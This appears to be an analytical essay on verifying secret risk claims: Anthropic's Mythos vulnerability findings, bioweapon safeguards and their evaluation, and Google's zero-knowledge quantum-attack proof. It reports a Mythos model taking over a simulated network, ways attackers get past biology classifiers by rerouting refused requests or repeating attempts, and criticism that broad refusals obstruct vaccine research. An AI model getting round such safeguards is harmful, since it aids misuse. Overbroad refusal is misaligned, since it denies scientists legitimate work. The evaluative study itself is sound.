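Someone could also abuse commitments by committing to a hundred different forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a code and marks any finding it withdraws, which makes this harder and lets outsiders count the withdrawn findings. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only its code and date, so they can't tell whether it was a harmless duplicate or an embarrassing mistake.

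### What outsiders could check

The best evidence that a flaw was real is that the software's maintainers repaired it. Open-source code is public, so anyone can compare it before and after the repair. Repairs have been slow. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted 75 repairs among the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects, or 14%. In November it counted 629 repairs among 5,087 flaws of all kinds, or 12%.

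Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost nothing had been fixed, and called it a big problem that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of publishing the details. Anthropic says that most open-source projects depend on volunteers who can't keep up, and that some had asked it to slow down. This explanation is plausible, but 63% of the reports behind the November total had gone to the projects without an independent check, some at the projects' own request, so part of the backlog may be mistaken reports.

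Six security firms checked a large sample of the flaws and corrected one of Anthropic's early figures. In April the company said that experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and it used that rate to estimate the number of serious flaws. By May reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as high or critical. The model was good at finding flaws but overstated their severity. In June VulnCheck, a security company, found that Anthropic spoke of 88 published advisories while its ledger showed only 27 repaired flaws. The ledger also left out the FreeBSD flaw, which has since been added.

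The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could test the model directly. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The network had no defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. The results are still strong evidence, because AISI designed the tests and did not need to rely on Anthropic's secret findings.

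Other researchers tried to find the same flaws with weaker models. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the faulty piece of FreeBSD code, and all eight spotted the flaw. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing service, but it published the full transcripts. AISLE had also picked out the right piece of code from a very large program, which spared the models most of the search. When Fort later showed six of the models the repaired code, three times each, they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. If 1 piece of code in 100 were faulty, models with that false alarm rate would raise about 67 alarms for every real flaw.

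Later attempts were more realistic. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models also found the FreeBSD flaw when scanning code without being told where to look. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar repeated this on about 50 files with two freely available models. They seemed at first to miss the flaw, but *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a sceptical blog post, says they eventually found it. The post adds that Niels Provos, the programmer who introduced the OpenBSD flaw in 1998, rediscovered it with older models. All these people knew there was a flaw to find, which makes a search easier, but they showed that Anthropic's most famous discoveries did not strictly require Mythos Preview.

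*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, assesses finding flaws separately from exploiting them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure exploitation, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was much less clear. In May, serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

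Most attempts to reproduce Anthropic's results therefore tested its weaker claim. Fort's small models suggested ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none of these matched the method Mythos Preview had used, and nobody tested them. The public evidence supports Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos Preview better than it supports the headlines about thousands of flaws.

### The charge of crying wolf

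*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, another post on the same sceptical blog, complains that only 7 of the 244 pages in Anthropic's official description of the model deal with the claim that it is too dangerous to release. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a wider criticism of those who warn about AI. He said that people were starting to discount the warnings because AI systems kept coming out without ending the world.

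Critics have better evidence for this charge than the GPT-2 story. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict rules for models that could threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned, a category it started at 10²³ training calculations. Meta had already let the public download a model above that limit, with no disaster. Other warnings can't be proved wrong because they give no date, including two famous statements from 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause and a one-sentence warning about extinction. That year the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043.

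The usual reply is that calling for caution is not the same as predicting a disaster. Scott Alexander defends this view in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the story of a patient trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was right to worry each time, because every drug is toxic at some dose and the doctor didn't know where the limit was.

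Suppose the chance of death is 1% at the first dose, 2% at the second, 5% at the third and 20% at the fourth. The patient has about a 92% chance of surviving the first three (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95). Even a doctor who states these risks accurately will therefore usually seem to have been wrong three times just before the risk becomes serious.

Alexander also explains when safe outcomes should count against someone who warned of danger. Suppose a listener is equally inclined to believe two people, one who puts the risk at 2% each time and one who puts it at zero. After three safe outcomes, the listener's confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. If the first had said 90%, it should fall to about 0.1%. The argument also applies only if the risk grows over time. Alexander's counterexample is someone who predicts before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy.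 Nothing makes that more likely each time, so repeated failed predictions should reduce trust in that person. AI does become more capable each year, and Alexander is right that this makes early safe releases poor evidence about later ones.

But the argument does more to show that the doctor is right to be cautious than that the doctor's warnings are useful. A doctor who gives the same warning at every dose can't help the patient tell the risk of 500 mg from that of 1,000 mg, but a blood test whose results got worse with each dose could. In AI, tests such as AISI's simulated network can help distinguish levels of risk, because they gave different results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI had little evidence of this kind to show in February 2019, which is a better reason to treat the two warnings differently than the character of the people who gave them.

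### Companies that warn about their own products

AI companies can also profit from their warnings, since a model that is too dangerous for the public sounds like a powerful product. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Participants were to pay several times the price of Opus 4.6 once their free credits ran out. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, were trying to convince investors that they would grow fast and governments that they were careful. Anthropic relaxed some of its safeguards after customers complained about refusals, while OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of its new Astra model to trusted testers.

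Commercial interests also give companies a reason not to issue warnings, because alarming statements invite regulation and a restricted release loses customers. These interests are therefore weak evidence that any particular warning is false, but they are still a good reason to want an independent check.

Listeners can also look at what the company gives up by issuing the warning. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several that sell security services, signed an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. The danger was real, since attackers had already targeted American water systems with code that AI had apparently written, but the companies gave up almost nothing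 by signing. Anthropic gave up more by keeping Mythos Preview off the general market, although paying partners and free publicity made up for some of the loss.

The public was sceptical of AI companies well before Mythos Preview. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% answered "not too much" or "none", as did 55% of about 1,000 AI experts. The public may not trust AI researchers much more. In 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted that AI scientists were careful about unintended consequences.

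People can distrust the companies and still take the danger seriously. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

None of these studies tested whether people believe a company that warns about its own product. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on accusations against Russia, in which an international court persuaded some groups whom the United States failed to persuade. If AI warnings work the same way, people would find the same test results more convincing from AISI than from Anthropic, but this is still a guess.

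## Safeguards against AI help with biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July. Both companies withhold the most informative details of their tests because those details could guide an attacker. If the safeguards work, no attack happens, but that was the likely outcome in any one year anyway.

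### The decisions of 2025 and what followed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new safeguards. Under the company's rules, a model needs them if it reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, or if the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and that it might remove them if it concluded that the model did not.

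OpenAI had made the same kind of claim about GPT-2. Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4 is more informative because its tests could have had either result. Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 with only the ordinary ones.

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of them. The classifiers are meant to stop long, step-by-step help with weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up, but they sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, and has more than 100 security controls to guard against theft of the model.

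OpenAI set out its own plans in June 2025 in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company expected its models to reach the level it calls "High". A model at that level, by a definition that BGR quotes, could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". ChatGPT agent, released the next month, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology.

Both companies have since gone further. Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could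 significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The public version of its strongest models now refuses a wide range of biological research questions that could serve good or bad ends. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026. In June it published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for defending against biological threats.

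### How a trial of added help works

Models now outscore experts on many written tests of biology, but Anthropic acknowledges that such tests cannot show whether a model's knowledge would help someone with a practical goal. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to work with a model and the internet, or with the internet alone. Experts then score the plans each group writes, or researchers observe what each group can do in a laboratory. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

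The early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares those published since 2023. Neither a 2024 trial with 15 teams nor Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found a significant benefit from using a model. For the 2025 decision, Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and participants using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic reported these as plain ratios. Since earlier trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants, a few unusually able people could have changed such ratios substantially.

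Two larger independent studies appeared in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where the two could be compared. But the LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them.

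*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the novices' accuracy rose only from about 5% to about 17%. Most answers were therefore still wrong. (The ratio of 4.16 comes from a statistical model, so it does not exactly match these averages.) Participants also knew whether they had an AI model to help them, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### The laboratory trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial of practical work, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience came in for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together represent the stages of making a virus in a laboratory, though the trial used no dangerous virus. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic,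 Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. The other 76 people had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

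Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. People with models also got further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

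Reporting that models "made no difference" would therefore overstate the result. Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the main result, and that the data are evidence against a large effect but cannot establish whether there was a small one.

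Modest gains at each step can add up to a serious gain overall that a trial with 76 people in each group could still miss. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If a model raised each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three would almost double, to 12.5%. In a trial of that size, this would mean about 5 successes in one group and 9 or 10 in the other, a gap that luck alone could fairly often produce.

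The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the study and had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication. Funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the trial's main question in advance, which made the result harder to manipulate.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

A person can copy a model's answer into a plan without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to notice when the answer is wrong, ask a better question and carry out the work by hand. Participants in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university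 training may gain more than novices because they can judge the answers. Neither of the two 2026 studies settles whether they do gain more, and Anthropic's first threshold describes people with some training.

Lack of practical skill seems to explain fewer of the novices' failures in the laboratory than the original analysis suggested. Some commentators had taken the result as proof that such skill, which people learn only by doing, protects the public from novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested that idea by examining the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them completed it, a success rate of 21% in the practical part. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination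 of materials and method that could have worked, which raises the rate to 41%.

Much of the failure thus came from bad planning, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Like the investigators of the Iraq intelligence, they found the error by reading the original records rather than the summary. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks and makes many of the tests, so it has a stake in the question. But anyone with access to the notebooks could repeat the first article's count.

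### The case against the warnings

Sceptics object that the companies design the secret tests, judge the results and then announce that their own products are dangerous. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wondered whether the warnings were a ploy to raise the companies' value before they went public, and guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests are the most realistic, but outsiders seldom have the resources to repeat them, and a fair repeat would require access to the model without its safeguards.

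The objection is weaker against the simpler tests. SecureBio makes several of these, and rival companies report scores on the same ones, so no single company controls the results. But the tests are becoming less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks no longer distinguish between models, although the hardest ones still do.

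OpenAI had already answered the broader complaint in its 2025 statement, which said it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what to do, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025). Under the cost-loss rule, this is a good argument for the narrow safeguards of 2025, which hardly affect most users. It is a weaker argument for the broader restrictions of 2026, because they also obstruct scientists working on vaccines and cures. A company that obstructs such work should give the public better evidence than "we could not rule it out". An outside reviewer who had seen the withheld results, as METR has for another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, could provide some of that evidence without publishing details that would help attackers.

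### What a year without an attack shows

The strongest evidence that a safeguard works would be a fall in the number of attacks, but attacks with biological weapons are too rare for that. Take a listener who gives equal weight to two views. On one, there is a 1% chance each year of a serious biological attack carried out with AI help. On the other, there is no chance at all. After a quiet year, Bayes' rule gives the first view

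(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%

| Years without an attack | Belief in the 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |
| 50 | 37.7% |
| 100 | 26.8% |

It would take about 229 quiet years for the record to favour the sceptic by ten to one. Testing the safeguards is even harder. If they cut the risk from 1% a year to 0.2%, the chance of a quiet year rises only from 99% to 99.8%. It would take nearly 290 quiet years for the record to favour working safeguards by ten to one, and by then nobody would be using the same models.

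The safeguards could still be well worth having. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.2% saves 800 lives a year on average, although in more than 99 years out of 100 it makes no visible difference. A year without an attack is therefore almost no evidence for either side, and better evidence has to come from events that are more common than attacks.

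### Blocked requests and banned accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that could also serve a weapons programme. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies.

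Anthropic did not disclose the scientists' names, their countries or most details of their work. It said that they were working scientists, that it was not accusing them of intending harm, and that identifying them could endanger them. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld this information partly because it was uncertain about their aims. Withholding it is fair to the scientists, but without it readers cannot judge whether Anthropic had stopped anything dangerous.

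The report is more convincing about the safeguards' weaknesses than about attacks prevented, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. The people behind the first case returned within days and changed their service to send requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models. In another case, the classifiers pushed a researcher on to Anthropic's weakest models, which probably limited the help. In three of the five cases, the work went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, not to restrict advanced research. The physician Céline Gounder notes in *Anthropic report* (2026) that the safeguards are voluntary and that no law requires them.

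A simple count of blocked requests would be even less informative. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users want to make a weapon, and its classifier flags 99% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, who would be students, scientists or just curious. The company could truthfully announce that it had stopped more than 10,000 people from getting dangerous information, even though only about 1% of them wanted to make a weapon.

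Referrals to the authorities can be better evidence, since police or intelligence officers can find out things that a company cannot, such as whether someone has bought equipment. But a referral shows only that the company was worried unless investigators confirm a real plot, and they may keep that secret for years. Governments could publish yearly counts of the referrals they received, investigated and judged serious, without describing any cases.

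### How well the safeguards resist misuse

Testers can try to break the safeguards themselves. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. Such tests need no real attackers, and testers can repeat them on each new model. Testers must also count the harmless questions that a model refuses, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Reflection AI, an American company, measures both kinds of refusal, though for harmful requests of all kinds. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its model Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

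A safeguard with a high score can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. This helps explain why OpenAI's head of safety said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company needed "near perfection", and why the company also wants people to watch for misuse that the automatic systems miss. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of mid-2025.

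These tests measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass, but not how many malicious users try to bypass them. They also cover only the methods the testers thought of. A company can still make a claim that outsiders could refute, such as that no one in a paid contest has gotten complete answers to a fixed set of secret questions.

### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing, and its maker cannot see the requests or ban the user. These models can therefore serve as a rough comparison group for the protected ones. When Reflection AI gave 13 of them a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous germs, they scored between 48% and 61%. Experts who answered questions in their own fields had a median score below 31%.

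Open-weight models are only months behind the best models with safeguards, so by late 2026 they had probably overtaken Opus 4, released in May 2025. If help at that level is enough to make an attack likely, Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4 only delayed the danger. The delay may still have been useful, but only if somebody used it to improve defences such as vaccines and checks on orders of genetic material.

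A period without attacks by users of open-weight models would be evidence against warnings of a high risk. If a listener thought there was a 50% chance that those models carried a 20% risk of an attack each year, two years without one would lower that belief to 39%. If the claimed risk were 1% a year, the same two years would barely change the listener's belief. Countries that did little about Y2K were a useful comparison because, if the sceptics were wrong, problems there should have been common and appeared quickly. But a biological attack could take years to prepare, and a comparison based on open-weight models leaves out the most capable models, which worry the companies most.

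The groups also overlap, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to an open-weight model, as the service in Anthropic's first case switched to more permissive models. If an attack followed, it would show that the danger was real but not that Claude's safeguards had failed.

Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because Beam does not materially add to the threat from similar open-weight models. That is a reasonable way to judge what one more release changes, but if every developer compares its model with the last few, models can become steadily more dangerous without any single release being judged to add much risk. A fixed standard, such as how well novices perform with only the internet, would avoid this.

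Researchers could set that standard by repeating Active Site's trial each year with the best open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, and with more people or easier tasks so that more participants succeed. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), which suggests that AI companies could pool the money or that government institutes could run such trials. Some written tests cost about as much. Nobody can withdraw or quietly change a model that others have already downloaded, so a sceptic could repeat the trial on the same model years later.

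## Google's proof of a quantum attack it did not publish

On 31 March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break a widely used form of encryption with about a twentieth of the hardware earlier researchers had estimated. It published the numbers but not the method behind them. As evidence it offered a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Unlike the hash commitments Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview, Google's proof was supposed to show that the secret method worked.

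### The claim and the reasons for secrecy

The encryption is elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the traffic on the internet. The private key is a huge secret number. The public key is the point you get by adding a fixed starting point on a curve to itself that many times, under a special addition rule. A computer can quickly work out the public key from the private one, but no ordinary computer can do the reverse in a reasonable time. In the 1990s the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it.

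*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimates that Shor's attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory built from hundreds of unreliable physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time. The best earlier design with a similar number of gates needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and twice as many qubits.

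On a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the attack would take 18 to 23 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to steal money while the owner was spending it. Nobody has such a machine. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits.

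The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, but the switch takes years. Babbush and colleagues feared that a detailed design would help attackers. They also thought silence was dangerous, because people who overestimate how difficult an attack would be may put off the switch. Publishing numbers without evidence could also do harm by frightening cryptocurrency owners. Google discussed the research with the US government before announcing it (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

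Craig Gidney, who designed the hidden circuits, had found the main improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual until others questioned whether that was wise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) puts the chance of a quantum computer able to break encryption "within years" above 10% but not above 50%. Under the cost-loss rule, that is high enough to justify switching early to quantum-resistant encryption for anyone whose equipment or secrets must stay safe for a long time.

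### How to prove something without revealing it

A common example, which Scientific American's *Hidden Proof* (2026) also uses, is to show that you have solved a sudoku without giving away the solution. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben that she has solved one. She disguises her solution by swapping the digits according to a secret rule, for example writing 7 for every 1 and 4 for every 2, and lays it out on 81 face-down cards. Ben then chooses one of these checks:

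- Anna turns over one row, column or box of his choice. It must contain nine different digits.
- Anna turns over the cards that lie on the puzzle's printed clues. They must match wherever the clues match and differ wherever the clues differ, which shows that she has solved the right puzzle.

Ben learns nothing about the solution from either check, because he doesn't know the rule and Anna chooses a new one for each round. He has 28 possible checks, one for each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes, and one for the set of clues. If Anna had no solution, she would fail at least one of them, so Ben would have at least a 1 in 28 chance of catching her in each round. Her chance of escaping for 300 rounds would be at most about 1 in 55,000.

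Google's proof is a short piece of data that anyone can check without interacting with Google. It shows that a public computer program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof. Others can confirm that the program produced 5, but they can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. This is possible because each step of a program follows from the previous one by a fixed rule. Software can turn those rules into equations, and the proof shows that the equations hold without revealing the numbers in them.

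### Google's checking program

Google's secret input was a quantum circuit, meaning a list of gates for a quantum computer to carry out in order. The circuit adds two points on the curve, which is the most expensive part of Shor's attack. An attacker would run it on a huge number of possible values at once, which takes a quantum computer. But Google had built it from gates that an ordinary computer can simulate on one value at a time, so an ordinary program could test it. The program did four things:

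1. It computed a hash of the circuit and published it, which committed Google to that circuit.
2. It used the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test inputs that were effectively random.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked that the answer was right.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they were within the limits Google had stated.

If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The chance has to be this low because Google could have kept making trivial changes to a bad circuit, each producing new test inputs, until one version passed by chance. At 1 in 2¹³⁰, nobody has enough computing power to do that. A circuit that passes may still give wrong answers on a small share of inputs, but Shor's attack can tolerate that.

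### One step and the whole attack

The figures in the proof are much smaller than those in Google's announcement because they cover only one step of the attack. The full attack on a 256-bit key involves 512 point additions. Google's design combines them in groups of 16, which leaves 32 steps, and replaces four of those with less demanding calculations. Each of the remaining 28 steps also requires three table lookups, which together take 3 × 2¹⁶, or about 197,000, gates.

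gates for the whole attack = 28 × (gates for one addition + 197,000)

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gates for one addition (proved) | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Gates for the whole attack (calculated) | 81 million | 64 million |
| Google's stated maximum | 90 million | 70 million |
| Qubits for one addition (proved) | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Qubits for the whole attack (calculated) | 1,191 | 1,441 |
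| Google's stated maximum | 1,200 | 1,450 |

The full attack needs only 16 more qubits than a single addition, because every step reuses the same qubits and the extra 16 control the additions. Bischoff treats the gate count for one addition as the count for breaking the encryption, which makes the attack look about 30 times easier than Google claimed.

### An accepted proof of a false claim

In April, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof for a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google's own software accepted the proof because Ryan had exploited two faults in the checking program.

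The first fault was that the program did not check that every instruction in the circuit was valid, and certain invalid instructions made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. Ryan's circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. The second fault let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, which made it possible to erase information. A quantum circuit has to be reversible and cannot simply erase its intermediate results, so avoiding that restriction made the circuit much easier to build. Ryan could have claimed any number of Toffoli gates. If he had chosen a believable one, nobody could have told from the proof alone that his claim was false.

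The cryptography had not failed, because the proof correctly showed that Google's program had run on a secret input and accepted it. The problem was that the program also accepted inputs it should have rejected. Google corrected the program and issued new proofs for its original circuits, and the revision record for Babbush and colleagues' paper notes the repair on 15 April. The corrected program still accepted those circuits, so they had not depended on the faults that Ryan found, but there could be other faults that nobody has found yet.

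Ryan was able to find the faults because Google had published the checking program with clear instructions. He concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in the software and the experts who check it rather than in the scientists who made the claim. This is still an improvement for someone whose warning rests on secret evidence, because outsiders can inspect the software. But a proof that has been public for two weeks deserves less trust than one that specialists have tried for a year to forge without success.

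### What the proof left open

A valid proof can leave out most of what people want to know. Google proved that it had a small circuit for adding points. To conclude that Bitcoin is in danger, a listener also has to accept that 28 of these additions make up a working attack, that half a million physical qubits would be enough to run it, and that someone may build such a machine before the switch to post-quantum cryptography is complete.

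The cryptography company Symbolic Software examined these gaps in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*. It found the calculation from one step to the whole attack reasonable, but noted that Google's paper did not calculate how errors in one step would build up over 28. If every step were wrong for 1% of values, errors could affect at most 28% of values by the end. This gap is probably not serious, because an attacker might only need to run the attack several times. The assumptions about hardware matter more. Engineers have achieved the necessary error rates only on small machines, and no mathematical proof can show that they will achieve them with 500,000 qubits.

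Some critics wanted a demonstration instead of a proof. Gutmann (2026), in *Two physics experiment questions*, accused Google of presenting its claims in a way that nobody could challenge. If the results were real, he wrote, Google only needed to publish a Bitcoin transaction signed with the key of Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unknown inventor. That would be an excellent test of a claim to be able to break the encryption already, but Google had said that no existing machine could run its circuits, so it could not have passed even if every number in its paper was right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, answering similar complaints in the comments to *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compared them to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. He suggested asking about error rates instead, because those show how close the machines are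 to being able to break the encryption.

Other specialists acted on the warning despite the gaps. Ostrovsky (2026) reported in Time that Bas Westerbaan of the internet company Cloudflare called the news "a real shock" and said the company would have to speed up its own switch to post-quantum methods considerably. Symbolic Software advised its clients to use these methods in all new systems, because switching too early wastes some money while switching too late could expose secrets for good. It is hard to say how much the proof contributed to these responses, because Google's quantum researchers already had a strong reputation and other evidence appeared at the same time. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) reports that a group at the California Institute of Technology openly published its own design for a much smaller code-breaking machine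 on the same day.

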